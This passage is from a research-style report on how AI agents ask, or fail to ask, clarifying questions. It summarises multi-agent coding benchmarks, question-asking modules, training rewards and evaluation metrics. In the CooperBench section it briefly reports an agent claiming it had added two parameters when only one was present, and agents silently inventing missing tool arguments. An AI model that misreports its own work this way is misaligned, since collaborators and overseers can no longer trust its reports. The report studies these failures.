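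Knowing that a run failed can influence the labels too. Pitre and colleagues' main labelling prompt presupposed a failure, and it found communication errors in 18.4% of failed debates. When they had a model label 500 successful debates with a prompt that didn't reveal the outcome, it found communication errors in 34.6%. They attribute the higher rate to minor problems that only the second prompt picked up. Because successful runs also contain communication errors, finding one in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure. A developer can get a better estimate by mixing in successful runs, hiding the outcomes from the labeller, and checking whether missing questions are more common in the failures.

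Khatua and colleagues used a stricter rule in *CooperBench* to avoid speculation. They attributed a failure to coordination only when the conversation contained explicit evidence of a coordination problem. If a problem was visible only in the code, they treated it as one agent's faulty work. This rule probably misses many silent assumptions, which often leave no evidence in the conversation.

### Two coding agents and a message channel

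*CooperBench* is still one of the best benchmarks for finding unasked questions, because each of the two agents knows only the feature it was assigned, and the tests show whether the combined program works. The agents edit separate copies of the code on separate machines. A message from one appears in the other's next prompt. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The table shows the share of the 652 tasks that succeeded.

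| Model | One agent adding both features | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

These results put a rough limit on what better questions and answers could achieve. Pairs of GPT-5 agents failed 469 tasks, and a single GPT-5 agent solved 132 more tasks than the pairs did. If perfect communication made a pair as good as one agent that knows everything, it would recover about 28% of the pairs' failures. The rest would remain because the tasks were too hard for GPT-5 in either arrangement. (A pair could in principle do better than a single agent, since each member has less work, so this limit isn't strict.)

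In a small test with 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. A team of four has six pairs of agents whose changes have to fit together, compared with one pair in a team of two, so agents might need to ask many more questions.

The agents spent between 3.3% and 20% of their steps on messages, depending on the model, and nearly a third of the messages from the models that sent the most were questions. But when Khatua and colleagues removed the message tool, the agents did no worse, with an average success rate across the five models of 17.6%, compared with 17.1% with the tool.

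Part of the explanation is that the agents used their messages to avoid merge conflicts, which software could resolve for them. If two agents edit the same lines, the standard merging program reports a conflict and stops. For GPT-5, standard merging succeeded in 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without, so the messages evidently helped the agents avoid conflicting edits. But after the researchers also used two automatic methods for resolving conflicts, both rates were 27.9%. The instructions may have encouraged this use of messages, since they told the agents to prevent merge conflicts and exchange exact line numbers but didn't suggest asking how the partner's feature would behave.

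#### A missing question, step by step

In one failed task, both agents were changing how a program opens files in a text editor. The first was adding support for several files at once.

1. The first agent told its partner that it had renamed the method `edit_file` to `edit_files`, which could now build a command for more than one file.
2. The partner's copy of the code still contained the old method. It wrote that it would continue "based on the current state I see" and mentioned `edit_file`.
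3. It then wrote code that inserted a single filename into a command.
4. After the merge, the program passed a list of files to that code. The command treated the whole list as one filename and failed because no such file existed.

The partner had good reason to suspect a problem at the second step, because it knew that the method it was relying on had a new name and a new purpose. It could have asked "Will you pass me one filename or a list?" The question was easy to answer, and the answer would have changed the code the partner was about to write. The first agent could also have prevented the failure just by objecting to the assumption its partner had openly stated, since stating an assumption helps only if someone reads it and compares it with what they know.

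Khatua and colleagues classify this case as "parameter flow", in which one agent works from an outdated description of the other's code. It makes up 1.3% of the symptoms they recorded. None of their ten symptoms is a failure to ask, so anyone searching the results for unasked questions would have to look under several labels.

#### Unanswered questions, wrong expectations and broken promises

GPT-5 assigned the symptoms, and human experts agreed with it in 48 of 50 cases. The two most common were duplicated work (33.2%) and incompatible designs (29.7%). Unanswered questions or requests made up 8.7%. In one of these cases, an agent noticed a conflict and asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" Its partner never replied, and both agents carried on without a decision.

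A separate check of the conversations suggests that poor replies are more common with some models. Depending on the model, between 0% and 21.3% of conversations contained a question that the partner left unanswered, ignored in its reply, or answered too vaguely to be useful. The true rates may be higher because the labelling model could assign only one communication fault to each conversation. A conversation labelled as having repetitive updates might also have contained an unanswered question that wasn't counted.

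Symptoms don't explain why a pair failed, so the researchers also read 50 failed runs and assigned a cause to each.

| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent clearly described its work, and the other acted as if that work didn't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised |
| Communication | 26% | The agents failed to convey plans, questions or updates |

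Unasked and unanswered questions mostly belong in the last row. With only 50 runs, that row's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%. The row also includes plans and updates unrelated to any question.

In the other two rows, an ordinary clarification question would often have changed nothing. In one case of duplicated work, the first agent was adding a type for identifiers called GUIDs and warned its partner that there would be a conflict if the partner added the type as well. The warning gave the partner the information that a question would have obtained, but the partner still announced that it would add the complete section, including the GUID type, and did so with an error. The merged program kept the faulty version and failed the tests.

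A broken promise is harder to detect because an agent can answer a question falsely. One agent promised to add two parameters to a piece of shared code and later reported that it had added both, but the merged code contained only one. If its partner had asked "Have you added both?", the agent would presumably have said yes. Asking it to paste the new line of code would have been more likely to expose the mistake. Khatua and colleagues recommend this kind of evidence for agents that can't see each other's files.

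### Following a question through to the work

A question improves the result only if somebody answers it and the answer changes what the asker does. A developer reading a record should therefore trace each question to its reply and then to the next action that depended on that reply. A question that nobody answered needs a different fix from one whose answer didn't change what the asker did.

| What the record shows | Fault | A possible repair |
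|---|---|---|
| A partner held the fact, and nobody asked for it | Unasked question | Have agents exchange key definitions before they start |
| A question with no relevant reply | Unanswered question | Have the harness repeat the question and hold back work that depends on it |
| A correct reply, and no change in the work | Unused answer | Have the asker write down what it will now do differently |
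| A promise or a claim that the work doesn't match | Broken commitment | Ask for the changed text or a test result |

Separating these faults also keeps a developer from expecting too much from a higher ask rate. Suppose agents ask half of the questions they need to, receive useful answers to 80% of those, and act correctly on 70% of the answers. They then close 28% of their gaps. If they asked every necessary question and nothing else improved, they would close only 56%. In a team where partners rarely reply, it may be better to fix that first.

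The successful runs in *CooperBench* include questions that were easy to answer and act on. In one run, two agents were each adding a class to the same library. One checked the file, noticed that their plans might overlap, and asked its partner to choose between two complete ways to divide the work. Each option said who would write each class and who would edit the shared list of exports. The partner chose the first and said which part it had already done. Careful wording can't guarantee a reply, since the unanswered "Which approach would you prefer?" also asked for a choice. But if the partner does answer a question like this one, a single word is enough to settle what both agents will do.

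Khatua and colleagues found such negotiations mostly in successful runs, and even there they were rare. Negotiating may be easier on simpler tasks, so it may not be why these runs succeeded.

### Inserting questions at handovers

A developer can also have a separate program ask the questions. *AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a module that reads every message between agents and can question one of them before the work continues, so the agents don't have to notice for themselves that a question is needed.

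Lin and colleagues first had annotators judge each message between agents in 824 records of agent teams, and sorted the errors into four types. The table adds examples from the quarterly report, and its last column shows how often one question from the finished module was enough in later tests.

| Error type | Example | Share of errors | Settled by one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | The partner sends totals without dates | 29.1% | 82.5% |
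| Signal corruption | A faulty formula makes the totals wrong | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Referential drift | The agents mean different months by "Q1" | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| Capability gap | An agent set up to write prose has to reconcile accounts | 6.8% | 49.5% |

Data gaps and referential drift, the two types that most resemble an underspecified request, make up 56.4% of these errors. This is far more than the 6.8% of labels that Cemri and colleagues gave to missing clarification, but the figures measure different things. Lin and colleagues recorded what was wrong with a message, whether or not the recipient could have noticed. They also looked only at handovers, so their total excludes errors that an agent made and corrected on its own. Nearly every data gap is a chance to ask, but an annotator using MAST would label many of them differently.

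The last column probably overstates the module's success, because it counts an error as settled if the module judged a second question unnecessary. If an agent replied confidently that its faulty totals were correct and the module accepted this, the error would count as settled.

#### The decision rule

At each handover, the module chooses whether to ask, which agent to ask, and what to say. Lin and colleagues express its aim as

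maximize E[*U*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *B*

where *U* measures success on the task, *C* is the cost of all the questions, and *B* is a budget. A budget works much like the cost per question in the value-of-information rule, because the less there is to spend, the more useful a question must be to deserve a share of it.

The module is a small language model, Qwen-3-4B. It first learned from examples in which a stronger model had decided whether to ask, whom to ask and what to ask. It then trained on tasks, receiving a reward at each handover: 1 if one question was enough, −1 if it had to ask again, and 0 if it asked nothing. Repeated questions carried an extra penalty, and a further reward depended on whether the team's final answer was correct.

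The reward at each handover has a weakness, because a pointless question usually needs no follow-up and so can earn 1, while silence about a serious gap earns 0. Only the reward for the final answer can penalize that silence. The handover rewards still seem to have helped. On a set of programming problems, the team solved 79.0% without the module and 83.6% with it. With a version trained only on the final answer, the team solved 79.7% and took longer. The first stage of training may have taught the module not to ask pointless questions.

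#### Gains and added cost

Lin and colleagues added the module to four existing frameworks and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Results improved in all 20 combinations of framework and test, by 1.6 to 4.5 percentage points. The average gain for each framework was between 3.3 and 3.5 points. The maximum gain of 4.69 points reported in the abstract comes from using GPT-5 to ask the questions.

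The trained module is attractive mainly because it is cheap. The table compares it with larger models on school-level math problems, using one of the frameworks.

| Who asked the questions | Correct answers | Added time | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 93.3% | none | none |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.6% | 18% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 29% | 34% |
| The trained module | 94.9% | 8% | 5% |

GPT-5 is much more capable than the agents it questioned, so its questions might have contained hints. Hints from a stronger model can't explain most of the gain, since GPT-4o-mini, the same model as the agents, achieved about three quarters of it as the questioner. It is less clear that the gain came from clarification, because any second look at a message may catch an arithmetic slip, and the main comparisons don't include a module that only tells the agents to check their work.

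The tests also made missing details easy to recover, because a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it. If one agent drops a detail, the module can get it from the agent that sent the message or from the problem itself. In *CooperBench*, only a partner busy editing its own copy of the code may know the missing fact. A module that reads messages also has nothing to inspect if the agents don't send any. One pair in *CooperBench* exchanged no messages, and its merged program crashed on loading because two files each needed the other to load first.

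## Getting agents to ask: instructions, separate checks and training

AgentAsk leaves the agents in a team unchanged and has another model ask the questions. Developers can also try to change the agents through instructions or training. Which change is likely to work depends on why agents don't already ask. Researchers have proposed several causes, and the table pairs each with a remedy that should help if that explanation is right.

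| Proposed cause | Remedy | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions make questions seem unwelcome | Change the instructions | Good: a short note more than doubled one model's questions |
| Models learn to continue text, so they fill in any blank | Tell the agent to ask when a tool call lacks a value | The remedy helps, but the cause is conjecture |
| An agent busy with the work doesn't check for gaps | Have a separate agent check | The remedy helps, perhaps for other reasons |
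| Human raters prefer an immediate answer to a question | Rate a question by the answer it leads to | The remedy helps small models, but the cause is mostly conjecture |
| Training rewards success and gives no credit for good questions | Reward the benefit of asking | Some support from experiments with small models |

A remedy can work even if the proposed cause is wrong. Aspirin relieves headaches, but people don't get headaches from a lack of aspirin.

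### Changing the instructions

The best evidence that instructions matter comes from an experiment by Pu and colleagues. They changed only a note about the user's availability, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a waiting supervisor more than twice as many questions as a busy executive. But instructions aren't always enough. Gulati and colleagues told agents that critical information might be missing, and Gemini 3 Flash still asked no questions. The same model's ask rate also varies widely between harnesses, so an instruction that works in one may fail in another.

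Anthropic recommends that developers train models to ask, and users of coding agents have begun to write their own rules. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a practitioner's guide to OpenAI's Codex CLI, recommends starting in plan mode, where Codex gathers context, looks for ambiguities and proposes a plan before writing code. It also suggests rules for AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. Under these rules, the agent asks when a task has no success criteria, refers to a service that isn't in the code, or uses a term that has several meanings in the code. When a request has several valid readings, the agent offers them as numbered options.

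Rules about particular gaps are probably more useful than a general instruction to ask questions, but the guide includes no test of them. Some would make the agent ask too often. For example, one rule requires it to ask whenever a request doesn't state the operating system or software versions, which it can often look up. The suggested file also includes a warning that guessing fails 91% of the time on ambiguous tasks. That figure comes from ClarEval, a benchmark of 2,250 programming tasks, each deliberately given a gap. Many everyday gaps are harmless, so an agent that applied the figure to every gap would ask far too often.

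#### Invented tool arguments

Some instructions target a single common mistake. To use a tool, an agent has to supply values called arguments. A revenue tool might need a start date and an end date, and "first quarter" gives neither. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Ask*, examined real users' instructions and found that agents tend to make up the missing arguments. The revenue tool would accept either 1 January or 1 April as the start date, so an invented date would not cause an error.

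Wang and colleagues built Noisy ToolBench, a benchmark of unclear requests, and Ask-when-Needed, a prompting method that tells the agent to ask the user a question whenever an unclear instruction hinders its work. They report that the method significantly outperformed existing methods for tool use on the benchmark.

The Ask-when-Needed paper attributes the invented arguments to next-token prediction, which trains a model to continue a text with whatever is likely to come next. This is plausible, because a field labelled "start date" nearly always contains a date rather than a question. But Ask-when-Needed changes the prompt, not the training, so its success can't confirm that explanation. It does suggest that models trained this way can still ask when given a reason to.

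The method also depends on the agent recognizing an obstacle. If the reporting agent has only considered January to March, it has both dates and can call the tool without asking. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, addresses this by representing uncertainty over the tool's arguments and the values each could take. It also separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about what the model predicts. If 1 January and 1 April are both listed as possible start dates, the agent can ask which one the user means, even if it strongly expects one of them.

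### Giving the check to a separate agent

An agent in the middle of a long repair may struggle to notice that the original request was unclear. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) argue that current agents are largely optimized to work autonomously, whereas human developers naturally stop to ask. They tested agents on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software repair tasks. In their system, one agent reads the history of the work and looks for missing information, while another explores and edits the code.

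The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figures for agents that couldn't ask and for complete requests come from the summary in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, as do the details below about when and how often the agents asked.

| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no way to ask | 54.8% |
| One agent works and decides when to ask | 61.2% |
| A separate agent looks for gaps | 69.4% |
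| Complete request | 70.4% |

The system with a separate checker asked questions in 68.8% of tasks, about three in each. On the tasks where it didn't ask, it solved 76.9%, and the agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6%, so not asking made almost no difference there. The published totals imply that the agent that couldn't ask solved only about 44% of the other tasks, compared with 66% for the system that asked. The system therefore asked mostly on tasks where questions could help.

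Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, also solved 69.4% of the tasks with a separate checker, up from 61.6% without one. But it asked questions in 87% of tasks, averaging 8.7, so a user would have had to answer more than three times as many as with Claude for the same overall success rate.

The timing of questions also differed between the two set-ups. With a separate checker, Claude asked 42% of its questions early in the work and 43% in the middle. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, which the guide interprets as a sign that it was slow to recognize its uncertainty. This fits the idea that an agent busy with the work forgets to check. But timing is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because late answers still helped with code repairs in the tests by Gulati and colleagues. A second agent also adds computation and a fresh reading of the task. To separate these explanations, researchers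 could give a single agent the same extra computation and see how much of the gain from adding a second agent remains.

A separate checker still has to recognize the gap. According to *CONTRA*, both direct prompting and Edwards and Schuster's method often miss necessary questions because they rely on the model to decide whether to ask. With four coding agents, each allowed five questions, CONTRA's filtered questions outscored both methods on a metric that rewards necessary questions and penalizes unnecessary ones.

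### Rating a question by the answer it leads to

Companies train assistants partly on human preferences. A rater compares several possible next replies in a conversation and picks the best, and training then makes similar replies more likely. Suppose a user asks for first-quarter revenue. One reply gives the total for April to June, and another asks whether the user means the calendar or fiscal year. The question looks unfinished next to the total, and the rater never sees the better answer it might have led to.

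Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why assistants tend to assume one reading of an ambiguous request. To fix this, they continue the conversation before rating the reply. If the reply is a clarifying question, simulated users who each have a different meaning in mind answer it, and the model then gives each of them a final answer. Whether the reply is a question or a direct answer, its score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected.

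If seven users in ten mean the fiscal quarter, answering "April to June" immediately scores 0.7. Asking "April to June, or January to March?" can score 1. Asking "Which quarter do you mean?" may get only the reply "the first". The model then still has to guess, and scores 0.7 again. Zhang and colleagues break ties in favour of the direct answer, so training would discourage this vague question. If all ten users meant the same thing, it would discourage any question.

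They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and tested them on factual questions from AmbigQA. Compared with standard preference training, training on the new ratings improved F1, a measure of how well the model's answers match the set that users expected, by 4% to 5%. When the models could choose between asking and answering, the accuracy of that choice improved by 3%.

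These results show that the way people or programs rate replies can affect how small models ask clarifying questions. They don't show that human raters are the reason commercial models don't ask, although the earlier study by Shaikh and colleagues also linked preference training to fewer checks of understanding. The remedy also has a weakness, which is that it penalizes asking only when a question ties with a direct answer. A question that helps one user in a hundred therefore beats a direct answer, even though it interrupts the other 99.

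### A reward that teaches guessing

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If the score measures only whether the agent finished the task, training may favour guessing. *The tests passed the patch still guessed*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, gave a coding agent a feature request that did not define the boundary of the change. In five of nine runs, the agent asked for clarification and stopped. In the other four, it changed the code without asking, and the code passed every test. Training that used those tests as the reward would favour the four runs that guessed.

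Suppose a developer trains the reporting agent on unclear requests, such as "first quarter", where its best guess is right 70% of the time, and on clear requests, where it is right 98% of the time. If the agent asks, the user always gives the right answer. The table shows the average reward for guessing and asking under three scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | Unclear: guess | Unclear: ask | Clear: guess | Clear: ask | What the agent learns |
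|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any finished report; a question ends the run with 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Always guess |
| 1 for the right report, 0 for the wrong one; questions are free | 0.7 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | Always ask |
| 1 for the right report, −1 for the wrong one, −0.1 per question | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.9 | Ask only when the request is unclear |

The third rule applies the value-of-information calculation during training, so the agent doesn't have to do it for each request. As before, the agent should guess only when it is more than 95% likely to be right.

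The agent also has to train with users who mean different things. When the user means the fiscal quarter, guessing "fiscal" earns 1 and asking earns 0.9, so an agent trained only on such tasks would learn to guess. When the user means the calendar quarter, the same guess earns −1, which is 1.9 less than asking. If 30% of users mean the calendar quarter, asking earns 0.3 × 1.9 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.5 more on average. But if 97% of the users in the training data meant the fiscal quarter, asking would earn less on average than guessing, and the agent would learn not to ask. At a company that usually means the calendar quarter, it would then assume the fiscal quarter without saying so and usually be wrong.

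### Rewarding what a question finds out

A developer can also reward questions for the information they obtain. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* does this with a small, separate model, Qwen3-1.7B, that asks questions and leaves the working agent unchanged. (CLARITI, the model from *Asking What Matters* (2026) that writes questions about software issues, has a similar role.) The paper uses simulated customer-service tasks from τ-Bench. After each tool call, Qwen3-1.7B reads the conversation so far and either asks the user a question or stays silent.

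During training, the researchers know the user's true goal, written out as a text *G*. For a question *Q* with answer *A* in situation *x*, the reward is

*R* = [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)] / *L*

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the goal text and *L* is the length of that text in tokens. An exchange that makes the true goal look more likely earns a positive reward, and silence earns 0. After 200 training steps, the average reward was about 0.15, which means that the exchange made each token of the goal about 16% more probable on average. An irrelevant exchange can distract the model and lower the probability of the goal, so a pointless question can earn less than silence even though the reward includes no charge for the user's time.

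In each situation, the model writes several questions, a simulated user answers them, and training favours the questions with above-average rewards. The simulated user reveals a detail only when the question is specific and relevant. Without that rule, "Can you tell me more?" could get as high a reward as a carefully chosen question.

The researchers trained the questioner only on retail tasks, then tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent doing the work was Qwen3-8B.

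| Questioner | Retail tasks solved | Airline tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's rating of question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, but the agent has the full request | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0 |

The gain over having no questioner is only about two retail tasks and one or two airline tasks. But even giving this agent the full request helped little, so good questions could not have helped much. The drop from 4.2 questions to 1.3 is stronger evidence that training made the questioner more selective.

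#### Recovering hidden details

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, instead reward the result of the whole conversation. Their assistant (Qwen3-8B) writes descriptions for an image generator. The researchers took 479 detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes its own version. The reward is the share of the hidden details that this version contains.

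The assistant holds 32 separate conversations about each request, and training reinforces those that score above the average for that request. If the assistant can guess a detail from the request alone, most of the 32 resulting descriptions will include it, so including it does little to raise a conversation's score above the average. Training therefore mainly rewards conversations with better questions.

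On 78 new requests, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2%, when both asked exactly one question per hidden detail. When neither could ask questions, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so training had improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses. The trained assistant's questions were 22 to 37 words longer on average, so the same number of questions took more effort to read.

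Training did not teach the assistant when to stop asking, because the researchers fixed the number of questions and it had no practice in deciding whether to ask another. When it could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details, it asked about 1.9 fewer than under the fixed schedule and recovered fewer details. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience and stop answering, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the assistant trained with patient users.

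### Comparing asking with carrying on

A question can reveal a lot without changing what the agent does. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, therefore compare how an agent performs with and without a particular question. They define the question's value as

*g*(*h*, *z*) = *Q*(*h*, *z*) − *V*(*h*)

where *h* is the conversation so far and *z* is the topic of the question. *Q* is the agent's expected score if it asks about *z* and then continues. *V* is its expected score if it continues as it normally would, which may include asking questions of its own.

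Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. The researchers run the agent several times from the same point in the conversation. With no added question, it scores 1 in one run and 0 in another, an average of 0.5. After a question about the user's arrival deadline, it scores 1 in both of two runs, so that question's estimated value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After a question about the preferred airline, it scores 0 in a single run, so that question's estimated value is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Estimates from so few runs are noisy, but training averages over many such comparisons.

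The comparisons train two models, a controller and the agent. The controller learns to predict the value of each question and asks the one with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. The agent learns from the runs that beat its usual score. The controller's predictions then help choose which questions to try in the next round.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues repeat this cycle because a question's value changes as the agent learns. A question has no value if the agent ignores the answer, but it becomes valuable once the agent learns to use the answer. If the agent also gets better at managing without the answer, the value falls again. When the researchers stopped updating the controller after its initial training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points across six tests.

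The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and compared CLEAT with 13 other approaches. The table shows some of the results. IN3 tests whether an agent asks about incomplete instructions and goes ahead with complete ones. Telepathy is an interactive task that they kept out of training.

| Approach | Travel planning | IN3 | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.7% | 65.7% | 49.1% |
| Prompt to reason before each step (ReAct) | 28.7% | 71.0% | 53.7% |
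| Ask when the estimated value of information passes a threshold | 49.2% | 71.9% | 39.0% |
| Training on example conversations | 50.5% | 77.5% | 39.0% |
| Training on task scores alone | 42.3% | 66.1% | 54.9% |
| CLEAT | 63.7% | 84.0% | 57.7% |

Training on task scores alone made the agent much better at travel planning, where it has to satisfy preferences the user hasn't stated, but hardly changed its ability to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones. This supports the idea that agents need a reward that shows what a question adds, at least for a model of this size. A reward for success can still teach an agent to ask rather than guess if the score depends on what the user wanted and the user replies.

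CLEAT had the highest average in all ten tests, but most of its leads were small. Outside travel planning and IN3, seven of its eight leads were under three percentage points, which is often no more than the variation between training runs. (The eighth uses a different scale.) CLEAT also penalizes the agent for asking questions only in tests that specify a penalty. The main results don't include question counts, so they don't show how much of the user's time the gains required.

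Detecting that information is missing is also easier than finding out what it is. CLEAT correctly identified whether details were missing in 84% of the IN3 instructions, but recovered only 68% of the missing details, weighted by importance. In another test with missing information, it answered 48% of the questions correctly but resolved every missing point in only 35%.

### New tasks, real users and partner agents

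The information-gain results show that a question can look good to a judge and still be unhelpful. Training on a judge's ratings worked as well as training on information gain for new retail tasks, but on airline tasks the judge-trained agent solved 8.0%, compared with 14.3% when no questions were asked. Rewarding questions for the information they gained about the user's goal transferred better. Training on example conversations can also fail to transfer. In the CLEAT tests, it nearly doubled the score on travel planning but lowered the score on Telepathy from 49.1% to 39.0%.

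The trained questioner also helped agents it had not been trained with. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% with no questioner to 27.0%, with about 1.2 questions per task. (The paper gives 27.3%, but its results for the individual agents average 27.0%.) An untrained questioner, the larger Qwen3-8B, asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered average success. With one capable agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, both questioners raised success from 33.3% to almost 40%, so the only benefit of training was fewer questions, 0.7 per task instead of 2.7.

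Only Pranav M R and colleagues tested their method with real users. Their 76 participants completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping when they liked. Each person worked with both the trained and the untrained assistant.

| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
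|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference | 0.018 | 0.035 |

People answered fewer questions and finished sooner with the trained assistant, and the final descriptions and images were closer to the originals. But they read and wrote more words, so the study doesn't establish that the conversation felt easier. The advantage was clear among people who answered three to five questions and absent among those who answered none or one, which suggests that the questions caused it.

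This is good evidence that an assistant can learn from simulated users to ask real people better questions. The study doesn't test whether the assistant can decide when to ask, because the assistant kept asking until the person stopped. The participants could also always find the answer by looking at the photograph, whereas a manager who requests a report may not have decided which quarter it should cover.

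None of these training methods had agents question other agents that had their own work to do. The closest test is τ²-Bench, where the agent has to coordinate with a simulated user, and CLEAT beat the best alternative there by only 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points. Simulated users generally know the goal, answer truthfully and have nothing else to do, whereas the coding agents in *CooperBench* sometimes ignored questions, and other partners may give wrong answers.

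An agent trained only with dependable partners will probably overestimate the value of asking a less dependable one. A developer could correct for this by training the agent with some partners who are sometimes silent, busy or wrong, and by reducing its reward according to how much of the partner's time it uses.

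## Testing whether an agent asks well

A developer who has changed an agent's instructions or training needs to know whether the agent now asks better questions or only more of them. A fair test needs four things.

1. Paired tasks. The developer writes each task twice, once complete and once with a gap. Agents should do well on the complete version and badly on the incomplete one when they can't ask, or the gap doesn't matter.
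2. An answerer with fixed knowledge. Every agent should question the same partner, who knows the same facts and follows the same rules about when to reveal them.
3. A cost per question, set before the test and in the same units as the score for the work.
4. A score for the final result, which compares the work with what the user wanted, including anything the request left out.

The developer also has to decide whether to count requests for permission as questions. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, 227 runs ended with the agent asking something, and in 120 of those it only asked for permission.

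### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose the developer gives the reporting agent 100 incomplete requests and 100 complete ones. The agent asks a question about 60 of the incomplete requests and 20 of the complete ones. Its recall is 60/100, or 60%, and its precision is 60/80, or 75%. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. A second agent asks about every request. Its recall is 100%, its precision is 50%, and its F1 is also 0.67.

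The two agents would give users very different results. As before, suppose a right report is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −1, and an agent that guesses the quarter is right 70% of the time. Assume also that both agents always get complete requests right and that users always answer questions correctly.

| | Selective agent | Agent that always asks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 100% |
| Precision | 75% | 50% |
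| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Questions | 80 | 200 |
| Wrong reports | 12 | 0 |
| Total score if a question costs 0.1 | 168 | 180 |
| Total score if a question costs 0.3 | 152 | 140 |

The second agent asks 120 more questions and prevents 12 wrong reports, or ten more questions for each report prevented. That is worthwhile if the penalty for each question is less than 0.2. F1 doesn't measure this tradeoff, so developers should publish precision, recall and task outcomes.

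Precision also depends on the mix of complete and incomplete requests. If only 20 of the 200 requests were incomplete, the selective agent would ask about 12 of those and 36 of the complete ones, and its precision would fall to 25% even though its behaviour had not changed. It would still ask about 20% of complete requests whatever the mix, so the developer should publish that rate too.

### Gaps that appear during the work

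*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks that each contain several gaps, called blockers. Half are software tasks and half are database queries. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". The researchers kept a task only if agents passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model passed it about 90% of the time when given all the missing information.

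Most of the gaps become visible only as the agent works. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 63% of the blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it could read only the task description. A test that allows questions only at the start would therefore miss much of what an agent can do.

A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with a list of blockers. If the question targets one, the agent receives a prepared answer; otherwise it receives "irrelevant question". Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, so needless questions lower it. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve. An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and an F1 of 14.5%.

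The table shows the results. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model and tasks | Passed with full information | Passed when it could ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
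| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro, software | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

Claude passed the most software tasks despite having the lowest published F1 (28%). A developer who chose between agents by F1 alone would pick Gemini, which had the highest F1 (42%) but passed fewer tasks.

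The pass rates can also make agents look worse at asking than they are, because one missed blocker fails the whole task. Suppose an agent has a 62% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently. It has about a 15% chance of resolving all four in a single attempt, and about a 38% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. The second figure happens to match Claude's pass rate on the database tasks, so an agent can ask most of the right questions and still fail most of the tasks.

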